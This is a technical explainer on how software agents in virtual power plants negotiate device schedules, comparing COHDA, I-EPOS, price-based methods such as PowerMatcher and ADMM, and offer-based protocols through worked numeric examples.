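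This argument holds only if the graph is connected, the agents keep running, and every message eventually arrives. If the only link to an agent drops the message with the final configuration, that agent keeps an older configuration and may run a schedule that doesn't fit the other agents' schedules. All agents must also rank any two configurations the same way, and the target and the lists must stay fixed.

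Breakdowns and forecast errors during delivery violate this last condition, because they change what a device can do. *Verteilte kontinuierliche Einsatzplanung in Dynamischen Virtuellen Kraftwerken* (Nieße, 2015) therefore introduces DynaSCOPE, an extension of COHDA that revises schedules during operation. Agents detect deviations from their own schedules and handle them in stages, which limits how much each deviation disturbs the rest of the plant.

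Even a negotiation that is certain to end can take too long. With 30 agents and 2,000 schedules each, the argument alone limits the number of improvements only to about $10^{99}$, although the simulated negotiations of Hinrichs and colleagues ended after about 170 time steps on average. For a plant that has to deliver at a fixed time, Hinrichs and Sonnenschein guarantee only that the agents complete one valid configuration before then, provided that the agents' computers are fast enough and message delays stay below a limit.

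After that, every configuration an agent publishes is better than the one it had before, so an operator can stop the negotiation early and still use the best result so far. All agents then have to carry out the same configuration rather than their own latest choices. If an operator stopped A and B at step 2, their latest choices would add up to 7 kW, even though B already had a configuration that met the target.

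The proofs do not limit how far the result can be from the target. Bremer and Lehnhoff credit the 2017 paper with a proof of local optimality, meaning that no agent can reduce the error by changing only its own schedule. The combination 3 + 8 is locally optimal, but other local optima can be much worse. Suppose a generator can produce 0 or 21 kW, a battery can stay idle or charge at 11 kW, and the target is again 10 kW. Running both would meet the target exactly. The generator alone would overshoot by 11 kW, and the battery alone would leave the group 21 kW short, so both stay off and miss the target by 10 kW, whichever agent starts. A plant with many units and hundreds of schedules for each has more ways to reach the target, but the proofs don't show how often it gets stuck at a poor local optimum.

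Hinrichs and colleagues considered exact methods for distributed search unsuitable. One, ADOPT, saves work when each agent's choice affects only a few others, but in a virtual power plant every schedule changes the sum that all the agents are trying to match. Another, SynchBB, makes the agents search in lockstep, which the researchers considered too slow.

### Penalties that other agents can't see

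In the 2013 version, Hinrichs and colleagues rank configurations by the sum of all the agents' weighted costs. When α is below 1, no agent can calculate this sum without knowing the others' penalties.

If each agent counts only its own penalty, the agents may disagree about which configuration is better. Suppose α is 0.65. For A, 3 + 8 has a cost of 0.65 and 6 + 4 has a cost of 0.70, because running at 6 kW carries a penalty of 2. For B, 3 + 8 also has a cost of 0.65, but 6 + 4 has a cost of 0.35, because its penalty at 4 kW is 1. If both start at once, A settles on 3 + 8 and B on 6 + 4, and neither accepts the other's configuration. A then runs at 3 kW and B at 4 kW, which misses the target by 3 kW. The two agents' weighted costs add up to 4.25, compared with 1.05 if both had accepted 6 + 4 and 1.30 if both had accepted 3 + 8.

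Agents could all calculate the same total if they published their penalties. Bremer and Lehnhoff write that COHDA messages probably also contain costs for the schedules they list. But owners would have to reveal these costs and could misstate them.

Other versions leave private costs out of the comparison, as Nieße and colleagues did with owners' preferences about cold starts. Schrage, Tiemann and Nieße (2022), in *A Multi-Criteria Metaheuristic Algorithm for Distributed Optimization of Electric Energy Storage*, use a threshold instead. The agent first finds the schedule that is best for its owner alone. It then considers only schedules that achieve at least a set fraction of that schedule's value to the owner, and chooses among them purely by the target.

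If a battery could save its owner €2.00 a day and the fraction is 0.8, the agent admits any schedule that saves at least €1.60. It would give up 40 cents for a tiny improvement in the match, but would refuse a schedule that saves €1.59 and closes a large gap. The threshold protects the owner from large losses, but unlike α, it doesn't let the agent weigh the owner's loss against the benefit to the group.

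In the 2025 version by Schrage and colleagues, each agent searches for a schedule with a high private profit, after subtracting a penalty for missing the target. The agent adopts that schedule only if it also improves the group's match to the target. All agents can calculate the match from the published schedules, so they again rank configurations the same way. But the result may no longer be locally optimal, because an agent rejects the most profitable schedule if it doesn't improve the match, even though a slightly less profitable one might have.

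In these designs, an agent's private interests determine which schedules it proposes, and the shared target determines which configuration is chosen. This is consistent with Nikolić and colleagues, who wrote in 2026 that COHDA accounts for only a single objective.

### Who announces the target and detects the end

In the 2013 version, a central operator did both tasks. Bremer and Lehnhoff instead describe one agent receiving the target at the start and the others learning it through messages. Stark and colleagues likewise include the target in the working memory that agents exchange.

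Someone still has to supply that target. In *mango*, a paper on a software framework for building agents, Schrage, Hörding and colleagues (2023) give the example of a grid operator that expects an overload and asks heat pumps to reduce their consumption. One agent acts as leader, tells the others the total reduction they need to achieve, and starts COHDA. An agent with a separate termination role announces the final result.

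Detecting the end of a negotiation is harder than announcing the target, because a message may still be on its way even when every agent is idle. The mango library's *mango_library.negotiation.termination* module uses an algorithm by Huang that accounts for messages in transit by attaching weights to them. One agent, often the one that starts the negotiation, serves as the controller and begins with a weight of 1. Every message carries part of its sender's weight, which the receiver adds to its own. An agent with nothing left to do sends its weight back to the controller.

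For example, if A starts, it might keep a weight of 1/2 and attach the other 1/2 to its first message. B attaches 1/4 to its reply and returns the remaining 1/4 to the controller once it is idle. The controller declares the end when it is idle and has recovered the full weight of 1, which can't happen while a message is still travelling because that message carries part of the weight.

Such a controller needs far less information than an operator that observes every agent, but it is still a single point of failure. If it breaks down, nothing signals that the negotiation has ended. The same happens if a message is lost, because its weight is lost too and the total never returns to 1.

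### How an agent represents its flexibility

In the choose step, an agent searches its device's flexibility. If it has a list of schedules, it can try them all. Every schedule on the list is feasible, and the list is finite, as the convergence argument requires. But a list can include very few of the schedules a battery could follow. A battery that can charge, stand idle or discharge in each of 96 intervals has $3^{96}$, or about $6 \times 10^{45}$, possible sequences before its capacity rules some of them out.

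A learned model can replace the list of feasible schedules. Bremer and Sonnenschein developed such models in *A Distributed Greedy Algorithm for Constraint-based Scheduling of Energy Resources*, using support vectors, a machine-learning method that finds the boundary of the feasible region. A decoder then corrects any proposal that the device can't carry out. If the gap is 6 kW all evening, the decoder for a 4.7 kW heat and power unit should return a schedule that stays at or below 4.7 kW, with lower output in some intervals if the heat store would otherwise overheat.

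A continuous model also removes the finite number of choices that the convergence argument depends on. In principle, agents could reduce the error by one watt, then by half a watt, and so on without end. Rounding the power values, or ignoring improvements below a minimum size, restores the argument. The model may also place the boundary slightly wrong, so that an agent commits to a schedule its device can't quite follow.

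Batteries and heat stores are especially hard to represent because what they can do in one interval depends on what they did before. Schrage, Tiemann and Nieße argue that support-vector models would need repeated, time-consuming training for storage, so they use a list of schedules that grows during the negotiation. For each storage unit, an evolutionary algorithm runs in the background, combining and altering schedules to find ones that serve both the target and the owner's purpose. That purpose might be to profit from price differences at a pumped storage plant, to use more of a household's own solar power, or to reduce a factory's peak load.

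Each addition to the list triggers the three steps again, even if no message has arrived, so a lack of messages no longer means that the agents have finished. A statistical filter ends a background search when improvements become too slow, and the negotiation must continue until every search has ended. Schrage and colleagues argue that Hinrichs's proofs still hold because each search eventually stops. With Huang's algorithm, an agent would also have to keep its weight until its search ended, or the controller could declare the negotiation over too early. Waiting for the slowest search can take very long, so Schrage and colleagues recommend relaxing this rule in practice.

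In their 2025 version, Schrage and colleagues get the upper and lower power limits for storage from a model called Amplify. The agent submits the remaining gap in each interval as a request. Amplify compares the request with the maximum charging and discharging power, tightens the limits to reflect the energy available, and returns the range that the storage unit can provide. The agent then takes its schedule from the edge of that range.

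The limits in different intervals depend on each other. A 1.5 kW battery with 0.3 kWh left can deliver at most 1.2 kW over the next 15 minutes, ignoring losses. It could deliver 1.2 kW in the following interval instead, but not in both. Two fixed limits per interval would allow both, so Amplify has to calculate the band from the whole series of requests and the stored energy.

For devices without storage, the 2025 version searches each interval separately. The agent picks a random power level within the device's limits and the remaining gap, compares its private profit there with the profit one step above and one step below, narrows the range and tries again. This search needs no list or training phase, and it suits that paper's simple generator models, which limit the fuel flow in each interval. It would not suit the heat and power units that Hinrichs and colleagues simulated, because searching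 each interval separately can't enforce the units' minimum time off after a shutdown.

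## I-EPOS, in which agents pass on only sums

A COHDA message lists a schedule for every agent the sender knows of, so it grows with the plant. I-EPOS, the Iterative Economic Planning and Optimized Selections protocol, replaces that list with a single summed schedule. Pournaras, Pilgerstorfer and Asikis (2018), in *Decentralized Collective Learning for Self-managed Sharing Economies*, tested it on making the total schedule as even as possible by minimising its variance, but the steps are the same when the agents aim for a target profile.

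### Why the agents form a tree

The agents form a tree. One agent is the root, every other agent has exactly one parent, and agents without children are leaves. An agent exchanges messages only with its parent and its children. The agents can build the tree themselves with a separate protocol such as AETOS.

The agents must be arranged in a tree because they can't tell from a sum whose schedules it contains. Suppose agent E sends its 5 kW to both F and R, and F adds its own 3 kW and passes 8 kW on to R. R would then count E's 5 kW twice. In a tree, only one path leads from E to R, so this can't happen. COHDA can use a graph with loops because every choice in its lists is labelled with an agent's name and a counter.

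### One iteration

The agents repeat a bottom-up phase and a top-down phase. With an altruism weight α of 1, so that only the target counts, each iteration runs as follows:

```
each agent stores, from the last iteration
    its own schedule
    the sum of schedules in each child's branch
    the total of all schedules

# bottom-up, starting with the leaves
wait for a proposed branch sum from every child
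try every combination of accepting and rejecting the children's changes
keep the combination with the smallest error
    (in the first iteration, accept all changes)
s = own schedule with the smallest error, given that combination
send the parent s + new sums of accepted branches + old sums of rejected ones

# top-down, starting with the root
receive the new total and a yes or no from the parent
    (the root works out the total itself and always has a yes)
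if yes:
    adopt s
    send each child the new total and the decision made above
if no:
    return to the schedule of the last iteration
    send each child the new total and a no
```

A change stands only if every agent above the one making it accepts it. A parent receives only the sum of the schedules in each child's branch, so it has to accept or reject all the changes in that branch together. A leaf has no agents below it, so the sum it sends its parent is its own full schedule.

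### A tree of three agents

Suppose R is the root and E and F are its children. The three agents have a joint target of 10 kW in a single interval. E can produce 2 or 5 kW, F 3 or 5 kW, and R 2 or 6 kW.

In the first iteration, E and F have no information about other schedules, so each proposes 5 kW, the closest it can get to 10 kW alone. R accepts both proposals and adds 2 kW, because a total of 12 kW is closer to the target than 16 kW. It then sends this total down the tree.

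In the second iteration, E subtracts its own 5 kW from the total and finds that the others produce 7 kW. If it switched to 2 kW, the total would be 9 kW, so it proposes that. F finds that switching to 3 kW would bring the total to exactly 10 kW, and proposes that. R now compares four combinations:

| R accepts | E | F | R | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither change | 5 kW | 5 kW | 2 kW | 12 kW | 2 kW |
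| only E's change | 2 kW | 5 kW | 2 kW | 9 kW | 1 kW |
| only F's change | 5 kW | 3 kW | 2 kW | 10 kW | 0 kW |
| both changes | 2 kW | 3 kW | 2 kW | 7 kW | 3 kW |

R accepts only F's change and keeps its own schedule. It sends down the new total of 10 kW with a yes for F and a no for E, so E returns to 5 kW. E and F both tried to correct the same surplus, as C and D did in the COHDA example. Their common parent stops them from overcorrecting forever, whereas COHDA uses a remembered best configuration for this.

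When α is 1, the error never rises from one iteration to the next, because the root can always reject every change and keep its own schedule. An operator can stop the negotiation after any complete iteration, and the agents will all hold matching schedules.

The root also receives the result of every iteration, so the end of the negotiation is easier to detect than in COHDA. The root can stop the negotiation after a fixed number of iterations, or as soon as the error no longer falls. Pournaras and colleagues point out that the second rule may stop the agents too early. An agent with several equally good schedules picks one at random, and a switch that leaves the error unchanged can make a later improvement possible. Waiting until no agent switches isn't safe either, because such switches could go on forever.

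### How owners' preferences enter

The 2018 version lets an agent weigh its owner's preferences when it picks its own schedule. With the altruism weight α in place of the paper's λ, which runs in the opposite direction, the agent picks the schedule $j$ that minimises

$$\alpha f_j + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{j}{p}\,\sigma .$$

Here $f_j$ is the global cost if the agent picks schedule $j$, and $p$ is the number of schedules on its list. The owner's favourite has rank $j = 1$ and the least favourite has rank $p$. The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the global costs $f_1$ to $f_p$, which measures how much the agent's choice matters to the group.

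This avoids the simple weighted sum's problem with units. If the agents measure power in watts instead of kilowatts, $f_j$ and $\sigma$ grow by the same factor and the choice stays the same. But the formula uses only the order of the schedules, as Pournaras and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore treats an owner who barely minds the second choice the same as one whom that choice would leave without hot water.

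Parents in this version still judge their children's changes by the global cost alone. If F's owner wants to go back to 5 kW after the second iteration, F can propose it, but R will refuse because the error would rise from 0 to 2 kW. No other agent has to approve R's own choice, so preferences carry more weight at the root than below it. When α is below 1, the root can pick a schedule its owner prefers even if that raises the error.

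Nikolić and colleagues changed this in 2026. In their version, an agent uses one combined cost both to pick its own schedule and to decide on its children's changes:

$$w_G\, G + w_L\, L + w_U\, U, \qquad w_G + w_L + w_U = 1.$$

$G$ is the inefficiency, which is the global cost of the summed schedules. $L$ is the average discomfort of the owners, and $U$ is the unfairness, which is the standard deviation of their discomfort. If $w_U$ is 0, then $w_G$ is the altruism weight α. (The paper itself uses the letter α for $w_U$.)

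If all agents use the same weights, the combined cost can't rise between iterations, for the same reason that the error can't rise when agents consider only the target. If owners set their own weights, each parent applies its own weights to its children's changes. An owner near the root would then help decide how much discomfort the owners below have to accept.

### Unfairness from two running sums

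The unfairness seems to require a list of everyone's discomfort, because it measures how far each owner is from the average. Nikolić and colleagues show that two sums are enough. For $N$ agents with discomforts $l_1$ to $l_N$, the definition is

$$U^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (l_i - L)^2 .$$

Multiplying out the square gives

$$U^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l_i^2 \;-\; 2L\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l_i \;+\; L^2 .$$

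Let $k$ be the sum of the discomforts and $K$ the sum of their squares. The average $L$ is $k/N$, so the second term is $-2(k/N)^2$ and the third is $(k/N)^2$. This leaves

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{K}{N} - \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^2}.$$

Agents can pass both sums through the tree just as they pass the summed schedules. Each agent adds its discomfort to one sum and the square of its discomfort to the other. To judge a proposed change, the agent takes the totals from the last iteration and adds the difference the change would make.

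In the three-agent tree, suppose that E's owner has a discomfort of 1 at 2 kW, F's owner has a discomfort of 4 at 3 kW, and all other schedules cause none. The agents give inefficiency and unfairness a weight of 0.5 each, and ignore average discomfort. The first iteration again ends at 12 kW, and E and F again propose 2 and 3 kW. R's decision now changes:

| R accepts | Error | k | K | Unfairness | Combined cost |
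|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither change | 2 kW | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| only E's change | 1 kW | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| only F's change | 0 kW | 4 | 16 | 1.89 | 0.94 |
| both changes | 3 kW | 5 | 17 | 1.70 | 2.35 |

R accepts E's change instead of F's. The group misses the target by 1 kW, but no owner has a discomfort of 4.

The standard deviation is low whenever discomfort is equal, even if everyone's discomfort is large. If all three owners had a discomfort of 4, the unfairness would be 0, so the agents also need to put some weight on average discomfort. The choice of fairness measure also matters. Nikolić and colleagues show that the same two sums can be used to calculate Jain's fairness index, $k^2/(NK)$, which is 1 when everyone has the same discomfort. In the example it is 1/3 whether E or F moves, because one owner bears all the discomfort either way. An agent using this index would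 rate the two options as equally fair and choose F's change, which meets the target.

The calculation needs no additional messages. In the household energy test of Nikolić and colleagues, each schedule has 144 power values, so a message with both sums contains 146 numbers. Agents that already pass on $k$ to calculate average discomfort have to add only one number, $K$, which can't be calculated from $k$. For example, discomforts of 0 and 4 have the same sum as 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 16 instead of 8.

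The formula is exact for any number of agents, whether or not they coordinate. Nikolić and colleagues also report that $U$ approaches the true standard deviation of an underlying distribution as the number of agents grows, assuming the discomforts are independent draws from that distribution. Coordinating agents violate this assumption. In the example, R rejects F's change because it accepts E's, so F's discomfort depends on E's. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold, but the protocol doesn't need it, since it aims to reduce the spread among actual owners.

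### How position in the tree matters

An agent's position in the tree determines what it knows when it chooses and who can overrule it. A leaf has the same role as the starting agent in COHDA. The two agents from the earlier examples meet their 10 kW target exactly when A is the leaf and B is the root, but get stuck at 3 + 8 = 11 kW when they swap positions.

*Structural Self-adaptation for Decentralized Pervasive Intelligence* argues that agents with unusually large or uneven schedules belong near the bottom of the tree. The closer such an agent is to the root, the fewer agents remain above it to compensate for its choice.

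To measure how much an agent's position in the tree matters, the same paper ran I-EPOS with a million random arrangements of 1,000 agents on each of several data sets. On household energy data, the variance of the total load was 71% lower with the best arrangement than with the worst. But such extremes were rare, and on each of the three data sets analysed, the standard deviation across arrangements was only around a tenth of the average result, so a random tree is usually a reasonable choice.

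The paper then tested 124 rules for sorting agents by features of their schedules. Putting the agents with the highest minimum power at the bottom beat about three quarters of the random arrangements, and the reverse order was about average. The best rule, based on a sine transform of the schedules, beat about 95% of them. With so many rules tested, the best rule's result is probably partly due to luck, but it performed almost equally well on all three data sets.

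Agents can also rearrange the tree during a negotiation. Each agent gets a new random score, finds a new parent and children with similar scores, and continues from a schedule it chose earlier. Changing places may not be enough, because if A and B swap positions but keep 3 kW and 8 kW, they are still stuck. They find the exact match only if A starts afresh as the leaf. The paper therefore compared agents that continue from their latest schedules with agents that return to those of an earlier iteration.

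Going back worked better on average, but made little difference on real data. It reduced the remaining variance by 11% on synthetic data and 0.3% on household energy data, but increased it by 0.3% on bike-sharing data. Rearranging mainly helped when the agents started from a poor tree. Finding new neighbours also takes extra messages, so a plant with an average tree has little reason to rearrange it.

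Because of this dependence on position, researchers usually average over many trees. *Discrete-choice Multi-agent Optimization* (2023) used 200 random arrangements, and Nikolić and colleagues used 1,000. A real plant that negotiates once has only one tree, so its result may be better or worse than the published average.

### How messages and computation grow

A tree of $N$ agents has $N-1$ links. In each iteration, one message goes up each link and one comes down, for a total of $2(N-1)$ messages. For 1,000 agents, that is 1,998 messages per iteration, or about 80,000 over 40 iterations. The total grows in proportion to the number of agents, but message length stays the same.

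The time per iteration grows much more slowly. In a balanced tree with two children per parent, 1,000 agents fit into ten levels, so each iteration takes 18 steps, nine up and nine down. A million agents need 20 levels and 38 steps. If each step took a tenth of a second, 40 iterations with 1,000 agents would take 72 seconds, plus computing time.

An agent's computation doesn't depend on the size of the plant. In each iteration, it evaluates every schedule on its list once, and a parent with $c$ children also compares $2^c$ combinations of accepting and rejecting their changes, which is 4 for two children and 8,192 for thirteen. In EPOS, the single-pass predecessor of I-EPOS, parents chose their children's schedules by comparing every combination of them. With five children and 16 schedules per child, that meant about a million combinations, compared with 32 in I-EPOS.

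Giving each parent more children makes the tree flatter and each iteration shorter, but more agents are then leaves, which have to choose without knowing what any other agent is proposing. In a balanced tree of 1,000 agents, half are leaves with two children per parent, and 93% with fourteen.

### A tree of sums and a graph of lists

| | COHDA | I-EPOS |
|---|---|---|
| Network | any connected graph | tree |
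| Content of a message | two lists of all known choices | one sum of schedules |
| Power values per message, for 1,000 agents and 96 intervals | up to 192,000 | 96 |
| When an agent chooses | whenever a message arrives | once all its children have reported |
| What it can accept or reject | a complete configuration | all changes in a child's branch |

If every COHDA agent sends at least one full message, the total volume of data grows with the square of the number of agents. In I-EPOS, the volume per iteration grows only in proportion to the number of agents. This doesn't necessarily mean that I-EPOS finishes sooner, because a COHDA agent can respond to each message at once, while an I-EPOS agent has to wait for its slowest child.

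The tree is also easier to break, because one failed link cuts off the whole branch below it, while in a well-connected COHDA graph information can take another path. *Holarchic Structures for Decentralized Deep Learning* (Pournaras, Yadhunathan and Diaconescu, 2018) proposes that the children of a disconnected agent become roots of their own smaller trees and continue negotiating there. These smaller trees can no longer adjust to changes elsewhere in the plant.

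I-EPOS and COHDA differ less in their objectives than the 2026 paper suggests. COHDA accounts for only a single objective, as the paper states, in the versions where agents rank configurations by the target alone, but the 2013 version by Hinrichs and colleagues already included local penalties. Agents in that version kept their penalties private, whereas agents in the 2026 version of I-EPOS pass on the sum of the discomforts. Agents with the same weights can therefore compare outcomes by the same total cost without a list of each owner's discomfort.

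## Coordination by prices, offers and learned policies

COHDA and I-EPOS agents need to know how far the group is from its target to choose well. A price can replace that knowledge. If producing power pays more when the group is short and less when it has a surplus, each agent can do what is best for its owner. Nobody has to set an altruism weight, because owners trade off their discomfort against money.

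### PowerMatcher

When retailers set prices in advance, every car may charge in the same cheap hour, as in Hirth's simulation. PowerMatcher, a Dutch system from 2004, avoids this by collecting each device's response to every possible price before setting one.

Kok (2010), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in the Electricity Grid, from Concept towards Market Introduction*, describes a tree of agents with the devices as its leaves. Each device's agent sends a bid up the tree. The bid is a function $d(p)$ that gives the power the device will draw at price $p$, with negative values for production. Concentrator agents add up the bids they receive and pass on the sum. The auctioneer agent at the top finds the price at which all the bids add up to zero and sends it back down. Each device must then draw or produce the amount its own bid gives for that price.

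Suppose a household has a heat pump and an electric car. The heat pump's agent bids for 2 kW at any price up to 25 cents per kWh. The car's agent bids for 6 kW at 5 cents, and for 0.3 kW less with each additional cent. A neighbour's gas-fired unit offers 5 kW at 10 cents or more. At 15 cents, the heat pump draws 2 kW and the car 3 kW, which together match the unit's output, so 15 cents is the clearing price. The auctioneer receives only the household's summed bid, which doesn't show how much of the demand comes from the car.

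By default, such a cluster balances its own supply and demand. To make it follow a target profile, the operator adds an objective agent that bids for the power the plant must deliver. In the example, if the plant has to export 1 kW, the clearing price rises to 18.3 cents and the car charges at 2 kW.

A generator's bid follows from its running cost $c$ and its output $P$:

$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p < c \\ -P & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

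For a heat and power unit, $c$ depends on how full the heat store is. Suppose gas costs 6 cents per kWh, and the unit turns 30% of it into electricity and 60% into heat. Each kWh of electricity then takes 20 cents' worth of gas and comes with 2 kWh of heat. If the house needs that heat, the unit saves the 13.3 cents that a 90% efficient gas heater would have used, so the electricity costs a net 6.7 cents. If the store is full and the heat goes to waste, the electricity costs 20 cents. Between these extremes, the agent has to judge what stored heat will be worth later, and Kok shows that cautious and risk-taking agents can reasonably bid differently. A battery's agent has even less information to base its bids on. It buys below one price and sells above another, and has to estimate both from past prices.

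PowerMatcher's great advantage is speed, because a device sends one bid and gets one price back, whereas I-EPOS may need dozens of iterations. Doubling the number of devices adds only one more layer of concentrators. *Dynamic Pricing by Scalable Energy Management Systems* (Kok, Roossien and colleagues, 2012) reports a test that reproduced the data traffic of a million households. A new price took an average of four minutes to reach the devices, which is fast enough for balancing markets. Kok also argues that owners do best by bidding honestly when a cluster has many devices of similar size, because no single device can then move the price much.

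But the auction settles only the next few minutes. An agent whose car needs two hours of charging, either now or tonight, can't express that choice in a bid for the current price, so it has to guess tonight's price. In the auction model of *On the Smart Coordination of Flexibility Scheduling in Multi-carrier Integrated Energy Systems* (2025), agents first optimise their own devices against several price forecasts and then derive their bids from the results. Poor forecasts will therefore produce poor schedules, even though the market clears.

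### Finding prices for a whole day in rounds

Dual decomposition can set a separate price for every interval of the day before delivery begins. It splits the group's problem into one small problem per agent, which the price then links. Khalid and Pournaras (2025), in *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange*, count such repeated price updates among the early and widely adopted ways of managing household demand. In each round $k$, every agent $i$ picks its best output at the current price, and a coordinator then corrects the price:

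$$x_i^{k+1} = \arg\min_x \left[ f_i(x) + \lambda^k x \right], \qquad \lambda^{k+1} = \lambda^k + s\left(\sum_i x_i^{k+1} - T\right).$$

Here $f_i$ is the owner's penalty, $T$ is the target and $s$ is the step size. The price $\lambda$ is a charge on each kilowatt an agent produces, so a negative $\lambda$ is a payment. If the group produces too much, the charge rises.

Suppose that agents A and B can run at any power level, with penalties of $(x-3)^2$ and $(x-8)^2$ and a joint target of 10 kW. At a price of $\lambda$, A's best output is $3 - \lambda/2$ and B's is $8 - \lambda/2$, so the total is $11 - \lambda$. This equals 10 when the price is 1, where A produces 2.5 kW and B 7.5 kW. Each produces half a kilowatt less than it prefers, and no other split of 10 kW has a lower total penalty. The agents can reach this split without revealing their penalty functions.

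The coordinator doesn't know these functions, so it has to approach the right price step by step. With a step size of 0.5, the price goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, halving the remaining error each time. With a step size of 2, the price alternates between 0 and 2 forever, and the total alternates between 11 and 9 kW.

ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, makes the search steadier by adding a quadratic term to each agent's problem:

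$$x_i^{k+1} = \arg\min_x \left[ f_i(x) + \lambda^k x + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(x + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j - T\Big)^2 \right].$$

The $x_j$ are the latest outputs of the other agents. A and B take turns, and the coordinator then updates the price with $\rho$ as the step size. The added term penalises an agent for the gap its choice would leave, so the agent moves towards the target even while the price is still wrong. With $\rho = 1$, the total in the example falls from 11 kW to 10.44 and then 10.25 kW. For two agents with convex costs, the method converges for any positive $\rho$. Larger groups usually use a version in which all agents calculate at once, each correcting an equal share of the gap.

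The quadratic term also helps with a device whose cost per kilowatt is constant. Under dual decomposition, such a device jumps from zero to full output when the price passes its cost. The quadratic term can keep its output between those two levels. However, agents then need the size of the gap as well as the price, which makes ADMM more like I-EPOS.

Unlike COHDA and I-EPOS, these methods offer convergence to the best possible result, provided the problem is convex. Convexity requires that a device can run at any level between two feasible ones, and that running at an intermediate level costs no more than the corresponding weighted average of the costs at those two levels.

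### Why no single price gives 6 + 4

In the original example, A can produce either 3 kW with no penalty or 6 kW with a penalty of 2, and B can produce either 8 kW with no penalty or 4 kW with a penalty of 1. A prefers 6 kW if $2 + 6\lambda < 3\lambda$, which requires $\lambda$ to be below −2/3. B prefers 4 kW if $1 + 4\lambda < 8\lambda$, which requires $\lambda$ to be above 1/4, so no price satisfies both conditions.

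| Price λ | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −2/3 | 6 kW | 8 kW | 14 kW |
| between −2/3 and 1/4 | 3 kW | 8 kW | 11 kW |
| above 1/4 | 3 kW | 4 kW | 7 kW |

To reach 6 + 4, A has to produce more than its owner would like and B has to produce less, but a single price raises or lowers both outputs together. Smaller penalties wouldn't help, because A would still need a payment and B a charge. Separate prices would work, but a coordinator that sets a price for each agent is in effect telling each one how much to produce.

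Dual decomposition does not converge here. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting price of 0, the totals are 11, 7, 14, 7 and 11 kW, and then the price returns to 0 and the cycle repeats. The average over the cycle is exactly 10 kW, but the plant has to carry out one of these combinations, and none of them totals 10 kW.

Schrage and colleagues warn that ADMM may not be usable for such scheduling problems because most methods of its kind require convex objectives. Nonconvex objectives do remove the convergence guarantee, but ADMM can still work as a heuristic. With $\rho = 1$, and with A starting at 3 kW and B at 8 kW, the surplus raises the price to 1 and then to 2, when B drops to 4 kW. The resulting shortage turns the charge into a payment of 1, A moves to 6 kW, and both agents stay there. With $\rho = 0.1$, however, A never moves, and B repeats a cycle of three rounds at 8 kW and one at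 4 kW.

### Making on/off devices fit

Prices work much better in large groups. With four copies of A, four copies of B and a target of 40 kW, a price of exactly 1/4 leads every A to choose 3 kW and leaves every B indifferent between 8 and 4 kW. If three Bs choose 8 kW and one chooses 4 kW, the group meets its target at a total penalty of 1. It would also meet the target if every A used 6 kW and every B used 4 kW, but at a penalty of 12. The case against prices is therefore strongest for a handful of large on/off devices and weak for thousands of small ones.

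The price still doesn't determine which B should switch. The total is 44 kW if none of the four switches and 28 kW if all of them do. Devices with slightly different costs would switch one after another as the price rose, but identical ones need another rule.

*Distributed Coordination of Deferrable Loads* (2020) breaks such ties with random numbers. Each agent sends a random number with its bid, and the auctioneer chooses a cut-off that brings demand as close as possible to supply. If the last device needs more power than remains, it runs with a probability equal to the remaining power divided by the device's power. For example, a 2 kW device runs with a probability of 25% when 0.5 kW remains. Demand therefore matches supply on average, and generators make up the difference each time.

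Another approach is to start by treating on/off devices as if they could be partly on. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this for power stations in a market simulation. It finds the best fractional solution, rounds each fraction to on or off, and then recalculates the output of the stations that are on. For A and B, the fractional solution is 3 kW and 7 kW. Rounding turns B's 7 kW into 8 kW, and since neither agent can then adjust its output, they again end at 3 + 8. The method needs enough adjustable devices to correct the rounding errors. For the same reason, the PowerMatcher example had a clearing price of 15 cents only because the car could charge at any level. *Automated Linear Function Submission-based Double Auction as Bottom-up Real-Time Pricing* (2015) states that the market can find a price where supply and demand meet if all agents submit continuous functions.

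### Announcing a task and collecting bids

Agents can also exchange specific offers, which suit on/off devices because an offer can be all or nothing. Frost, Veith and Fischer (2020), in *Robust and Deterministic Scheduling of Power Grid Actors*, trace many of these offer-based protocols to Smith's contract net protocol. In that protocol, an agent with a task announces it to the others, along with the criteria for ranking bids. Agents that want the task submit bids. The first agent awards the task to the best bidder and informs everyone. The winner may then split the task and announce the parts in the same way.

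Owners act on their own interests when they decide whether to bid and at what price, while the announcement specifies the shared target. This works well for a single, clear-cut task, such as replacing a broken unit, but less well when several bids have to fit together. Suppose an agent needs 5 kW and receives three all-or-nothing bids, each priced at 2: 4 kW from a battery, 3 kW from a heat pump that would switch off and 2 kW from a car that would stop charging. If the agent first accepts the bid with the lowest price per kilowatt, it takes the battery and is left 1 kW short, and neither remaining bid matches that gap. The heat pump and the car together would have supplied the full 5 kW.

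Recent systems still use this exchange. In *EnergyTwin* (2025), a microgrid simulator, aggregators and local agents exchange calls for proposals, responses and acceptances, and then carry out the contracts. *Market Strategy Evaluation for Prosumers in Local Electricity Markets* (2026) uses similar messages in an auction rather than a contract net. Its 33 household agents send "propose" or "refuse" messages to an auction agent, which accepts or rejects the proposals, and all accepted trades take place at a single clearing price. Each household runs its battery first and offers only what is left over, so the auction determines who buys from whom but has little influence on when the devices run.

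### Trades between two households

In bilateral trading, two agents negotiate directly, without an auctioneer. If one household earns 10 cents for each kWh it exports and its neighbour pays 20 cents to import, any price in between leaves both better off. One agent proposes a quantity and a price, and the other accepts, refuses or makes a counter-offer. Each owner need only consider its own gain, and a failed negotiation affects nobody else.

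However, such a trade doesn't bring the group closer to its target. Only the bills change if both households keep their schedules, and if they change them, neither has a reason to consider the effect on the total.

Khalid and Pournaras use direct exchange only after households have agreed on schedules with I-EPOS. The households then swap parts of their schedules to improve comfort. A matchmaking service finds a household with the power value another wants. If the two swap values for the same interval, the group's total stays the same, so owners can pursue their own interests without affecting the target.

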